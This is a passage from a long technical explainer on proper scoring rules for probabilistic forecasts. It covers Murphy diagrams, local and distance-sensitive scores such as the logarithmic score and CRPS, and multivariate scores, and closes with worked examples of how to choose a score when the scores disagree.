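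Buja and colleagues designed this adjustment for fitting models. If all the weight sits on one threshold, the loss counts weighted errors, which is an unstable criterion for fitting. A narrow but smooth weight avoids that problem while still concentrating on the decision at hand. They expect the largest benefit for simple models, such as linear ones, that can't match the true probabilities everywhere. Such a model may separate the cases well at any single threshold but need different parameter values for each one. A flexible model has less to gain because it can come close to the true probabilities under any of these scores.

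### Comparing forecasters at every threshold

Which of two imperfect forecasters scores better may depend on the score's weights. Ehm and colleagues propose plotting each forecaster's mean elementary score against the threshold t. They call the plot a *Murphy diagram*, after Allan Murphy, who pointed out in 1977 that rankings of probability forecasts can depend on the score. Each forecaster's mean score under any proper rule is the area under their curve after weighting by w, so the mean Brier score is twice the unweighted area.

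In the earlier case, the chance of rain is 80% on half of all days and 20% on the other half. The table gives points on the curves of three forecasters over a long record of such days.

| Threshold t | States the true 80% and 20% | Says 90% and 10% | Always says 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 15% | 0.075 | 0.100 | 0.075 |
| 30% | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.150 |
| 50% | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.250 |
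| 70% | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.150 |
| 85% | 0.075 | 0.100 | 0.075 |
| 95% | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Mean Brier score (twice the area) | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The truthful forecaster's curve is never above the other two, so the truthful forecaster scores at least as well as the others under every proper rule. Ehm and colleagues call this *dominance*.

The other two curves cross. The exaggerated forecasts are better for people with thresholds between 20% and 80%, while the constant 50% forecast is better for people with thresholds of 10% to 20% or 80% to 90%, such as the person in the calibration section whose umbrella cost 0.85. A proper score that puts nearly all its weight on those two outer bands would rank the constant forecast above the exaggerated ones, whereas the Brier and logarithmic scores rank it below them.

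Between one forecast value and the next, each mean elementary score is a straight line in the threshold t, so with real data it is enough to compare the two forecasters just on either side of each value they used. In a short record, the curves can still cross by chance. For wind-speed forecasts, Ehm and colleagues add 95% confidence bands to the difference between two curves. The bands hold for one threshold at a time, so over many thresholds some differences will look significant by chance.

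The same plot works for forecasts of an average. The elementary score is |y − θ| if the threshold θ lies between the forecast and the outcome y, and 0 otherwise. Ehm and colleagues interpret this score as the regret of an investor who can pay θ now for an uncertain future revenue y. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026) uses the plot to compare two models that set insurance premiums. The model built with LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, scored better than the other at most thresholds. The usual score for such models, the Poisson deviance, weights each threshold by 2/θ, so low premiums count most.

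Taggart and colleagues show that, for quantile forecasts, the area under the curve up to some limit gives a threshold-weighted score, a type of score that solves the forecaster's dilemma.

When the curves cross, *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) offers a weaker form of dominance, which compares the areas under the two curves, accumulated from one end of the scale. This resolves more comparisons, but the result again depends on the chosen weights.

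### Scores that use only what happened

With three or more outcomes, a decision no longer depends on a single threshold. One way to sort the scores is by which changes to a forecast leave its score the same. A *local* score depends only on the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. The logarithmic score is local, and by Fischer's theorem, introduced earlier, it is the only local proper score for three or more outcomes, apart from rescaling and added constants.

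The proof is short if the penalty is smooth. Let s(x) be the penalty when the forecast gave probability x to what happened. Suppose the true chances are q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on, and an honest forecaster considers moving a tiny amount of probability from outcome 2 to outcome 1. The expected penalty changes in proportion to

q₁ · s′(q₁) − q₂ · s′(q₂).

Suppose the penalty s(p) depends only on the probability p forecast for the outcome that occurs, and two outcomes have true chances x and y. If the forecast matches the true chances, moving a little probability from the second outcome to the first changes the expected penalty at the rate x · s′(x) − y · s′(y). A proper score must make this rate zero, because otherwise moving probability one way or the other would lower the expected penalty. Hence x · s′(x) = y · s′(y) whenever x and y can be the chances of two different outcomes. With a third outcome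 to take up the remainder, x and y can be any two positive numbers that add up to less than 1. Any two positive numbers below 1 can each be paired with the same very small third number, so x · s′(x) has the same value for every x between 0 and 1. Calling this value −c gives s′(x) = −c/x, and so s(x) = −c · ln x plus a constant.

With only two outcomes, y is always 1 − x, so the only condition left is the weaker symmetry condition, which the Brier score met and JSD failed. Waghmare and Ziegel give a similar short proof for densities, starting from the entropy.

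José Bernardo, who proved the result for densities, argued that a judge of scientific conclusions should consider only the probability given to a small interval around the true value. Gneiting and Raftery call this debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have argued for scores that give credit for near misses.

For numerical outcomes, a wider definition of "local" allows the score to use the slope and curvature of the density at the observed value as well as its height. The best-known example is the *Hyvärinen score*,

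(ln f)″(y) + ½ · ((ln f)′(y))²,

where f is the forecast density and the dashes mark first and second derivatives. Many flexible models give a density only up to an unknown multiplier, called the *normalizing constant*. Finding it means integrating over every possible outcome, which is hopeless if an outcome is, say, a whole image. Multiplying f by a constant adds a constant to ln f, which disappears when one takes the derivative. The Hyvärinen score therefore doesn't need the constant. Waghmare and Ziegel report that *score matching*, the method of fitting models by this score, contributed to the rise of diffusion models, which generate images, audio and video. They also cite a proof that every local score of this wider kind, except the logarithmic score, can do without the constant.

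A drawback of the Hyvärinen score is that it barely depends on how much probability a forecast gives to each of several well-separated peaks. Suppose the temperature is equally likely to be near 10 or near 20 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1 degree around each. A forecast with the right peaks but a 90% chance of the lower one adds 0.51 to the expected logarithmic score, but less than 0.00001 to the expected Hyvärinen score. This is because the slopes of the two log densities differ only around 15 degrees, where almost no outcomes fall.

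### Scores that use the whole list of probabilities

The Brier, quadratic and spherical scores also count how the forecast spread the rest of its probability. The spherical score belongs to a larger family, the *pseudospherical* scores:

−pᵢ^(α−1) / (sum of pⱼ^α)^((α−1)/α), for any α above 1.

Setting α = 2 gives the spherical score. As α approaches 1, the score plus 1, divided by α − 1, approaches −ln pᵢ, so the family runs from the spherical score to the logarithmic one. The score divergence is

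(sum of qⱼ^α)^(1/α) − (sum of qⱼ · pⱼ^(α−1)) / (sum of pⱼ^α)^((α−1)/α).

Gneiting and Raftery print the second term with p and q exchanged, which appears to be a slip.

Multiplying every pⱼ by the same number doesn't change a pseudospherical score, so it can also be computed without the normalizing constant. Waghmare and Ziegel mention its use for fitting models over discrete outcomes for this reason. But the formula still requires a sum over all the outcomes.

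None of these scores depends on which wrong outcomes received the probability. Suppose tomorrow can be cold, mild or hot, and it turns out hot. One forecaster gave cold, mild and hot probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and another gave them 30%, 50% and 20%. The second forecast was closer, since mild is next to hot, but both get a Brier score of 0.98 and a logarithmic score of 1.61.

### Scores that credit near misses

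The *ranked probability score* applies the Brier score to cumulative probabilities. The first forecaster gave "cold" a 50% chance and "mild or colder" an 80% chance. Neither happened, so the score is 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.89. The second gave them 30% and 80%, so the score is 0.09 + 0.64 = 0.73. The CRPS does the same with every temperature as a threshold. The scoringrules documentation describes Matheson and Winkler's general method, which applies any proper yes/no score to the event "at most x" and adds up the results over x. Using the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score gives a *continuous ranked logarithmic score*.

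This recipe connects the numerical scores to Schervish's theorem. The CRPS adds up Brier scores over all temperatures x, and each Brier score adds up elementary scores over all probabilities t. The CRPS therefore averages over every user who acts when the chance of exceeding some temperature is above some level. Ehm and colleagues show that the same elementary scores can also be used to grade quantiles. Protecting crops when the 90% quantile is above 35 degrees is the same as protecting them when the chance of more than 35 degrees is above 10%. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) point out in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* that adding up quantile scores over all levels from 0 to 1 and doubling the result therefore gives the CRPS again.

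For joint forecasts of several numbers, the energy score from the section on divergences has a general form with an adjustable power β:

E‖X − y‖^β − ½ E‖X − X′‖^β,

where ‖X − y‖ is the straight-line distance between a draw from the forecast and the observation, X′ is a second independent draw, and β is between 0 and 2. With β = 1 and a single number it is the CRPS. At β = 2, as shown earlier, it is no longer strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel show that the energy scores are the only kernel scores that stay the same when one shifts or rotates the forecast and the outcome together, and that change only by a constant factor when the units change.

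### Joint forecasts and correlation

The energy score is strictly proper, but it responds weakly to errors in the dependence between variables. Pic and colleagues cite studies that found it more sensitive to errors in the mean than to errors in the spread or the correlations, and that it discriminates less well between forecasts as the number of variables grows.

The *variogram score*, which Scheuerer and Hamill proposed in 2015 to address this, compares forecast and observed differences between locations. For each pair of locations i and j, it takes the squared gap between the forecast's average of |Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^p and the observed |yᵢ − yⱼ|^p, where p is a power the user chooses. The score is a weighted sum of these squared gaps, which can give more weight to pairs that are close together.

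Suppose the temperatures in two neighboring towns are normally distributed with standard deviations of 1 degree and a correlation of 0.8. The table gives the expected scores of three forecasts, with β and the variogram's power both set to 1.

| Forecast | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|
| The true distribution | 0.843 | 0.145 |
| Right for each town, but treats the towns as independent | 0.868 | 0.534 |
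| Right correlation, but 5 degrees too warm in both towns | 6.26 | 0.145 |

Ignoring the correlation worsens the energy score by only 3%, which might not be detectable in a short record, but it more than triples the variogram score. The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecast that is 5 degrees too warm everywhere has the same difference between the towns as the true distribution and so gets the same score.

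Pic and colleagues treat the variogram score as an example of a general construction, which transforms the forecast and the observation in the same way, applies a proper score to the results, and adds up several such scores. The sum is always proper. They recommend several simple scores of this kind over a single complicated one, since each simple score shows which feature of the forecast is wrong.

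### Scores that use only a summary

The squared error of the mean, the quantile score and the Dawid-Sebastiani score use only one or two features of the forecast, so none of them is strictly proper. For joint forecasts, the Dawid-Sebastiani score uses the mean of each variable and the *covariance matrix* Σ, which lists how strongly every pair of variables varies together:

ln det Σ + (y − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − m),

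where m is the list of forecast means and det Σ is the determinant of the matrix. The second term is a squared distance that counts a miss for less in directions where the forecast was uncertain. For normal distributions the score is equivalent to the logarithmic score, and it remains proper for any others with a usable covariance matrix. An ensemble with no more members than variables doesn't have one, because the determinant is then zero. A weather service that forecasts a thousand locations with fifty model runs must therefore simplify the matrix first.

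Some summaries of a distribution, such as the variance, cannot be scored on their own. A score for the variance alone would have to make 0 the best report when the temperature is certain to be 10 degrees, and also when it is certain to be 20. Expected scores are linear in the true distribution, so 0 would also be the best report for a fifty-fifty mixture of the two, whose variance is 25. The mean avoids this problem because any mixture of two distributions with the same mean also has that mean. The variance can be scored together with the mean, as in the Dawid-Sebastiani score.

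### The main scores compared

In the table, p and q are the forecast and true probabilities, f and g are the forecast and true densities, and F and G are the forecast and true probabilities that the outcome is at most x. X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from the truth.

| Score | Type of outcome | What it uses | Score divergence | Strictly proper? | Main weakness |
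|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary, at threshold t | Yes/no | Which side of t the forecast is on | \|q − t\| if t lies between p and q, otherwise 0 | No | Serves only users with that threshold |
| Brier | Yes/no or categories | All the probabilities | Sum of (pⱼ − qⱼ)², halved for yes/no | Yes | Hardly separates small probabilities |
| Logarithmic | Any, with probabilities or a density | Probability or density of what happened | KL(q‖p) | Yes | Infinite penalty if the forecast gave zero |
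| Spherical | Categories or a density | All the probabilities | Length of q × (1 − cosine of the angle between p and q) | Yes | No credit for near misses |
| Quadratic | Numbers with a density | The whole density | ∫ (f − g)² dx | Yes | No credit for near misses |
| Hyvärinen | Numbers with a smooth density | Slope and curvature of ln f at the outcome | Half the average squared gap between the slopes of ln f and ln g | Yes | Nearly ignores the balance between separate peaks |
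| Ranked probability | Ordered categories | Cumulative probabilities | Sum of (F − G)² | Yes | Treats all steps between categories as equal |
| CRPS | Numbers | Cumulative probabilities | ∫ (F − G)² dx | Yes, if means are finite | Hard-to-predict cases dominate averages |
| Energy | Several numbers at once | The whole joint distribution | E‖X − Y‖^β − ½E‖X − X′‖^β − ½E‖Y − Y′‖^β | Yes, for β below 2 | Weak response to wrong correlations |
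| Variogram | Several numbers at once | Average differences between pairs | Weighted sum of squared gaps between the average differences | No | Unaffected by a bias shared by all variables |
| Quantile, at level α | Numbers | One quantile | Area between G and the level α, from the true quantile to the forecast one | No | Ignores the rest of the distribution |
| Dawid-Sebastiani | One or several numbers | Mean and variance | Twice the KL divergence between normal distributions with the same means and variances | No | Ignores the shape of the distribution |

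No score in the table can reliably show whether a forecast treats the most extreme outcomes correctly. Waghmare and Ziegel report a 2019 result by Brehmer and Strokorb that, under weak conditions, for any true distribution there is another with an entirely different tail whose expected score is arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. For example, suppose the outcome follows a normal distribution, and a forecaster mixes in one part in a million of a second distribution in which huge values are far more common. The forecast then overstates the chance of sufficiently extreme values by an enormous factor, but the mixture adds at most about a millionth to the expected logarithmic score. Its CRPS divergence is a trillionth of what the second distribution alone would have, because that divergence squares the gap between the cumulative curves.

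## Which proper score should one use when they disagree?

Every proper score ranks the true distribution first, but two proper scores can rank a pair of imperfect forecasts in opposite orders. More data doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the expected scores themselves are in a different order. Waghmare and Ziegel, who cite a 2020 paper by Andrew Patton on this point, see no alternative to choosing a score that suits the application.

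### An overconfident forecaster and a cautious one

Suppose an event has a 95% chance of happening each day. Forecaster A always says 99.9%, and forecaster B always says 85%.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Expected spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (true) | 0.048 | 0.199 | −0.951 |
| A: 99.9% | 0.050 | 0.346 | −0.950 |
| B: 85% | 0.058 | 0.249 | −0.944 |

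A wins under the Brier and spherical scores, and B wins under the logarithmic score. Under the Brier score, only the distance from the true probability in percentage points matters, and A is closer. Under the logarithmic score, A's penalty is 6.9 on the one day in twenty when the event does not happen, while B's is only 1.9.

The two errors also affect different people. A misleads those who should act only if the probability exceeds a threshold between 95% and 99.9%, and B misleads those whose threshold is between 85% and 95%. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score's weight rises from 8 at 85% to 21 at 95% and about 1,000 at 99.9%, so it penalizes A's error much more heavily.

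If the days are independent, A's expected lead in total Brier score reaches twice its standard error after about 290 days, and B's expected lead in total logarithmic score does so after about 540. More days of data make both conclusions firmer. A short record can hide the conflict, because A leads under both scores until the event first fails to happen. The probability that the event happens on all of the first 20 days is 36%.

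### When the rankings must agree

Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, give conditions under which all strictly proper scores rank two forecasters the same way in expectation. Both forecasters must state the correct distribution given what they know, and one must know everything the other knows. The better informed one then has the better expected score, with a tie only if their forecasts always coincide. This holds because the better informed forecast is the true distribution given all that either forecaster knows, so no other forecast can have a better expected score given that information. Earlier proofs by DeGroot and Fienberg and by Bröcker covered a finite list of outcomes, and Holzmann and Eulert extended the result to numerical outcomes.

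Forecasts for the same day issued on Thursday and on Friday can meet these conditions, because the Friday forecaster has all the information available on Thursday. The simulation of product lifetimes by Taggart and colleagues also included three forecasters whose distributions were correct given what they knew, each knowing more than the last. The CRPS and the logarithmic score both ranked them by how much they knew.

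Calibration alone doesn't guarantee that proper scores will rank two forecasters the same way. Suppose it rains on half of all days. Forecaster C gives a 100% chance of rain on 7% of days, 0% on another 7%, and 50% on the rest. Forecaster D says 70% on half of the days and 30% on the other half. Both are perfectly calibrated, but neither knows everything the other knows.

| Forecaster | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
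|---|---|---|
| C | 0.215 | 0.596 |
| D | 0.210 | 0.611 |

D wins under the Brier score and C under the logarithmic score, which gives more credit for certainty. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) shows that for forecasts of a mean, which include the chance of a yes/no event, one forecaster can dominate another even if their information isn't nested. It is enough that both are calibrated and that one's forecasts are more spread out in *convex order*, meaning that the average of every convex function of the forecast is at least as large for that forecaster. C and D fail this condition because C's forecasts reach further towards the ends of the scale, while D's vary more in the middle.

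Real forecasts contain errors as well, so these conditions seldom hold exactly. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) gives an example with forecasts of shares, such as the proportions of three ingredients in a mixture. A forecast that gives the smallest part only 2% scores better than another forecast under squared error but worse under the logarithmic score. The paper also identifies a special case without such conflicts, in which the forecaster predicts a particular kind of average that comes from a curved geometry of the shares. But users would first have to decide that they want this average, and they can't determine this from the data.

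### How often the choice changes a ranking

Many researchers have thought the choice hardly matters. Staël von Holstein wrote in 1970 that different scores lead to essentially the same rankings, at least for average scores. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, found the rankings highly correlated, although some individuals moved many places from one score to another, especially with more than two outcomes.

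Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, found much larger differences in forecasts of world events. They ranked ten members of the public on their answers to the same 21 yes/no questions, in which "yes" meant a change from the status quo, such as a new leader or conflict. They did this with the Brier score, the logarithmic score and a beta-family score with α = 9 and β = 3, which puts most of its weight on thresholds around 75%. The table shows five of the ten forecasters.

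| Forecaster | Brier rank | Logarithmic rank | Beta rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

Among ten forecasters answering 21 questions, the rank correlation between the Brier and logarithmic scores was 0.15, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Forecaster 1 ranked third by the Brier score but last by the logarithmic score because of a few extreme forecasts that turned out wrong. Seven of the ten had a mean logarithmic score worse than the 0.693 they would have received for forecasting 50% every time, so misplaced confidence was common in this group. With so few people and questions, a single surprise can move someone several places, and Merkle and Steyvers note that the correlations might vary less in a larger group.

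Proper scores can disagree less on professional forecasts. In 2011, Boero, Smith and Wallis compared UK inflation forecasts by the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee with those in a survey of outside forecasters. The quadratic, ranked probability and logarithmic scores ranked the two sets similarly.

The choice of score also affects training. In the sea-level pressure study, fitting the same ensemble with four proper scores gave multipliers from 1.62 to 2.41 ("Which scores are proper, and how can one tell?"). Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, tested this on TabPFN and TabICL, large neural networks trained in advance to predict one column of a table from the others. They trained the networks further on several datasets with different proper scores, then evaluated each result with more than one score. Changing the training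 score changed performance under the evaluation scores, and training on a score did not always give the best result under that score. They recommend choosing the evaluation score to fit the decision and treating the training score as a setting to tune.

### Too cautious or too confident

Savage argued in 1971 that any reason for preferring one proper score to another must come from how real forecasters depart from the ideal. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, follows this advice by comparing two forecasts with equal and opposite errors, such as 60% and 80% when the true chance is 70%.

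| Score | Score divergence of 60% | Score divergence of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Logarithmic | 0.0216 | 0.0282 |
| Spherical | 0.0127 | 0.0097 |

When two forecasts have equal and opposite errors, the logarithmic score favors the more cautious one, the spherical score favors the more confident one, and the Brier score treats them alike. Machete proves this for yes/no events in general and finds the same pattern for densities, under some conditions on the errors. The quadratic score and the CRPS also treat equal and opposite errors alike.

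Real errors in spread are rarely equal and opposite in this sense. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) compares a forecast that is too wide by some factor with one too narrow by the same factor. The table shows the case where the truth is a standard normal distribution and the factor is 2.

| Score | Divergence if the standard deviation is 2 | Divergence if the standard deviation is ½ |
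|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.318 | 0.807 |
| Quadratic | 0.066 | 0.133 |
| Spherical | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| CRPS | 0.092 | 0.046 |

The logarithmic and quadratic scores favor the wide forecast, the CRPS favors the narrow one, and the spherical score rates them equally. These rankings depend on which errors one counts as equal. If the two standard deviations are 1.5 and 0.5, each 0.5 away from the true value of 1, the CRPS favors the wider forecast (0.028 against 0.046, where lower is better). Landsgesell and colleagues report that Buchweitz and colleagues proved in 2025 that a broad family of scores, including the CRPS and the logarithmic, quadratic and energy scores, penalizes overestimation and underestimation unequally.

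Machete suggests choosing a score based on these tendencies. Overstating the chance of extreme inflation could cause panic buying, so the spherical score would be preferable for inflation forecasts. Understating the chance of drought in the UK could leave water companies unprepared, so the logarithmic score would be preferable for drought forecasts. This advice only works while the event is unlikely. If the true chance of drought is 10%, the logarithmic score ranks a forecast of 15% above one of 5%, but if the true chance is 90%, it ranks 85% above 95% and so favors understating the danger. Weighting the thresholds asymmetrically addresses the same concern more directly.

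### Should a score give credit for near misses?

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred, and several statisticians consider this its main virtue. Du gives four arguments for it.

One reason to use the logarithmic score is that it has a plain meaning. If one forecaster's average logarithmic score is better than another's by ln 2, or one bit, the first gave what happened twice as much probability, on geometric average. Another is that it determines how fast a gambler's money grows if they spread all of it over the outcomes in proportion to their forecast probabilities. A bookmaker who sets fair odds from a forecast with a worse logarithmic score than the gambler's should expect to lose money to that gambler, even if the bookmaker's forecast has a better CRPS.

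Du's third argument is that scores such as the CRPS can reward a forecast that gave the outcome little or no probability. Suppose a forecast says that the temperature will be either 10 or 20 degrees, with equal chances, and it turns out to be 15. The CRPS is 2.5, the same as if it had been 10 or 20. A forecast that gave 15 degrees a 10% chance, and 0 and 30 degrees 45% each, gets a worse score of 6.1. If the first forecast has smooth bumps around 10 and 20 instead of single values, it gets its best score at 15, because the CRPS is best when the outcome is at the median of the forecast.

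The fourth argument is that the CRPS ranking of two forecasts can depend on the units. Wind power depends on the cube of the wind speed, so a forecast of one implies a forecast of the other. As with the epidemic counts earlier, such a transformation changes differences in CRPS but not in logarithmic score. In Du's example, one forecast has the better CRPS for speeds below 11.5, but after cubing it has the better CRPS for speeds up to about 11.9. Cubing therefore reverses the ranking when the observed speed is between those two values.

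Supporters of distance-sensitive scores think that near misses deserve credit. Edward Epstein proposed the ranked probability score for ordered categories in 1969. Staël von Holstein later defined precisely when one forecast is farther from the outcome than another. At every boundary between categories, the farther forecast puts at least as much probability on the side away from the outcome, and at some boundary it puts more. The ranked probability score adds up the squares of these probabilities, so the farther forecast always scores worse. Du points out that this definition doesn't determine which of two forecasts is farther when one is closer on the left and the other on the right, as in the temperature example. Under a different definition from 1970, the ranked probability score isn't sensitive to distance.

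The dispute has been especially sharp over football forecasts. In 2012, Anthony Constantinou and Norman Fenton recommended the ranked probability score because match results are ordered, with a draw closer to a home win than an away win is. Edward Wheatcroft argued in 2021 that accounting for this order does not help with the usual purposes of scoring. In two simulation experiments, the logarithmic score did better than both the ranked probability score and the Brier score.

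For example, suppose one forecast gives the true chances of a home win, a draw and an away win, which are 45%, 27% and 28%, and a rival forecast gives 45%, 32% and 23%. If the matches are independent, the gap between their logarithmic scores reaches twice its standard error after about 875 matches, while the gap between their ranked probability scores takes about 1,290. The forecasts give the same chance to "home win" and different chances to "home win or draw", so the ranked probability score compares them only by whether the away team won and ignores the evidence in how often matches were drawn. When one of the two forecasts is true, the theorem that Lerch and colleagues use for extreme events applies, and no test is more powerful than one based on the logarithmic score. The theorem gives no such guarantee when both are wrong.

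The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Du reports that Bernardo and Smith favor a local score for "pure inference", where the only question is which account of the world the outcomes support, but think other scores suit practical problems such as stock control. The bookmaker has no reason to care how near a miss was, but someone who sells wind power loses money in proportion to errors in power, so the CRPS of power is the relevant score for them. The reversal in Du's example reflects a real difference between losses in speed and losses in power.

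### Confident errors about rare events

The logarithmic score heavily penalizes a forecast that gives a tiny probability to an event that then happens, while the Brier score penalizes it only slightly more than a forecast of a few percent. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance each year, and one forecaster says 0.001% while another says 3%. On average, the first forecaster gets the better Brier score and the second gets the better logarithmic score.

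| Forecast | Brier divergence | Logarithmic divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.0001 | 0.059 |
| 3% | 0.0004 | 0.009 |

The Brier score ranks the forecaster who understated the chance a thousandfold as the better one. An insurer who used that forecast to price a £100,000 policy would charge £1 for cover that costs £1,000 a year on average, while the other forecast would give a price of £3,000. For this insurer the thousandfold understatement is far worse, which agrees with the logarithmic score. For someone deciding whether to take a precaution that is worthwhile only if the chance is above 10%, both forecasts lead to the right choice.

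Reinhard Selten raised the main objection to the logarithmic score in 1998. As Du summarizes it, the score implies that small differences between small probabilities matter a great deal, and that assigning zero probability to an extremely improbable event is an "unforgivable sin". Du replies that forecasters who assigned zero to an event that then happened called it impossible when it was only improbable, and that they should replace their zeros before publishing.

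This reply is convincing for professional forecasters who know the rule, but less so for people with little practice. *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (Bickel, 2010) describes exams in which students give a probability to each possible answer and are marked with a strictly proper score. Under an uncapped logarithmic score, a student who gave 0% to one right answer would fail the exam, however well they did on the other questions. Under the Brier score, the student would lose marks for that mistake only on that question.

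### Should the right top category always win?

In machine learning, a forecast over several categories is often reduced to a single guess, the category with the highest probability. Ahmadian, Ghatee and Wahlström (2024), in *Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks*, object that proper scores can rank a forecast that gives the wrong guess above one that gives the right guess.

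| Forecast | Top category | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 34%, 33% | right | 0.653 | 1.079 |
| 51%, 49%, 0% | wrong | 0.520 | 0.713 |

Some researchers call a score *superior* if every forecast that gives the correct category the highest probability scores better than every forecast that doesn't. To achieve this, they add a fixed penalty whenever the category with the highest probability is wrong.

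Ahmadian (2026), in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, works out how large the penalty must be. With c categories, the worst Brier score for a right guess comes from a nearly even forecast and approaches 1 − 1/c. The best Brier score for a wrong guess comes from a near tie between two categories and approaches ½. The penalty has to exceed the difference,

(c − 2)/(2c),

which is 0.167 for three categories and 0.45 for twenty. The 2024 penalty was 1 − 1/c, which is four times as large as necessary for three categories and about twice as large for twenty. For the logarithmic score, the penalty must exceed ln(c/2). Both thresholds are zero for two categories, where the ordinary scores already rank every right guess above every wrong one, apart from ties.

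The added penalty is the zero-one score, which is proper, so adding it to a strictly proper score gives another strictly proper score. This holds only if a fixed rule decides which category counts as the guess in a tie. If every tied category counts as right, forecasters can avoid the penalty by always giving equal probabilities. With true chances of 50%, 30% and 20% and the 2024 penalty, the honest forecast has a worse expected score (0.953) than the uniform one (0.667). If every tie counts as wrong, a forecaster who believes two categories are tied for most likely can improve their expected score by slightly favoring one of them.

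Superiority therefore doesn't conflict with honesty, but it changes the ranking of imperfect forecasts, sometimes for the worse. Ahmadian found that the published software for the 2024 method combined its penalty with a Brier score divided by the number of categories. With 13 categories, this has the same effect as adding a penalty of 12 to the undivided score. Suppose the true chances are 40% for the first category, 35% for the second and 25% spread evenly over the other eleven. One forecaster swaps the first two chances and gets the rest right. Another gives 90% to the first category, 10% to the second and 0% to the rest.

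| Forecaster | Brier divergence | With a penalty of 12 | With a penalty of 0.43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps 40% and 35% | 0.005 | 0.605 | 0.027 |
| Says 90% and 10% | 0.318 | 0.318 | 0.318 |

With the large penalty, the second forecaster wins despite assigning zero probability to eleven categories that together occur a quarter of the time. The smaller penalty, just above the minimum of 0.423, keeps the sensible order.

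The evidence that superiority improves the choice of models is weak. The 2024 paper reports better classification when its scores are used to choose which saved version of a network to keep, but its experiments used the scores with the oversized penalty, which comes close to counting errors. Ahmadian's own test used two sets of photographs and handwritten digits, each under four conditions. On a scale from 0 to 1, classification results were on average only 0.004 better with the 2024 penalty than with a penalty just above the minimum, and the 95% interval for the difference included zero. The test also couldn't separate the effect of superiority from the effect of giving errors more weight.

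The motivating example is doubtful, because the second forecast in the first table is perfect if the true chances are 51%, 49% and 0%. Its best guess will still be wrong 49% of the time, and each time a superior score will rank the nearly uniform forecast above it. Someone who needs only the best guess can report the share of right guesses next to a proper score, to assess the guesses and the probabilities separately.

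### What no score can settle about extremes

Brehmer and Strokorb found that a forecast with the wrong tail can score almost as well as the true distribution, and choosing a different score doesn't solve this problem. The threshold-weighted scores from earlier sections help with a *given* threshold if the record contains enough outcomes above it.

Evaluating forecasts at even a single threshold can require an impossible amount of data. Suppose the true chance of a flood is 1 in 100 each day and a forecast gives 2 in 100. If days are independent, the gap in logarithmic score between this forecast and the truth reaches twice its standard error after about 2,000 days. If the chances are 1 and 2 in 10,000, it takes about 200,000 days, or 560 years. Beyond the range of the record, confidence in a forecast has to rest on something else, such as physical limits on how high the river can rise or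 a statistical model of extremes.

### From the decision to the score

Any decision problem with known losses produces a proper score. The score is the loss, given what happened, from the action that would be best if the forecast were true. The best action under the true distribution has the smallest expected loss, so the score is proper, though not always strictly. Lerch and colleagues describe this construction for single-number forecasts, and *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) applies it to allocating resources during epidemics. The choice of a score can therefore start from how people will use the forecast.

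1. **Write down the decision and its costs.** If a clinic loses four times as much from each missing vaccine dose as from each spare one, its loss is proportional to the quantile score at 80%. If it acts on a yes/no event at one known threshold, its loss is the elementary score at that threshold.
2. **If there are many users, or the costs are uncertain, spread the weight over the plausible thresholds.** The Brier score suits thresholds spread evenly over the scale. The logarithmic score suits bets, insurance and other uses in which the difference between 0.1% and 0.01% matters. An asymmetric score suits users who mostly act at low thresholds.
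3. **For numerical outcomes, ask whether near misses cost less.** If they do, use the CRPS in the units in which the user loses money or time, with a threshold weight if only high values matter. If the aim is to find out which model the data support, and the forecasts have densities, use the logarithmic score.
4. **Choose the score before looking at the results, and tell the forecasters.** *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) gives two reasons. Otherwise an evaluator could pick whichever score favors a particular forecaster, and forecasters can only respond honestly to a rule they know. The announcement should also say how the evaluator will treat zeros and missing forecasts.
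5. **Check whether the ranking survives a change of score.** If a second proper score or a Murphy diagram ("How is the family of proper scores organised?") gives a different order, publish both results and say which users each forecaster serves better.

Which of the two forecasters at the start is better depends on the probability above which the user should act. The true chance is 95%, so a user with a threshold of 90% should act and needs A, because B's forecast of 85% would lead them not to. A user with a threshold of 97% needs B, because A's forecast of 99.9% would lead them to act when they shouldn't.
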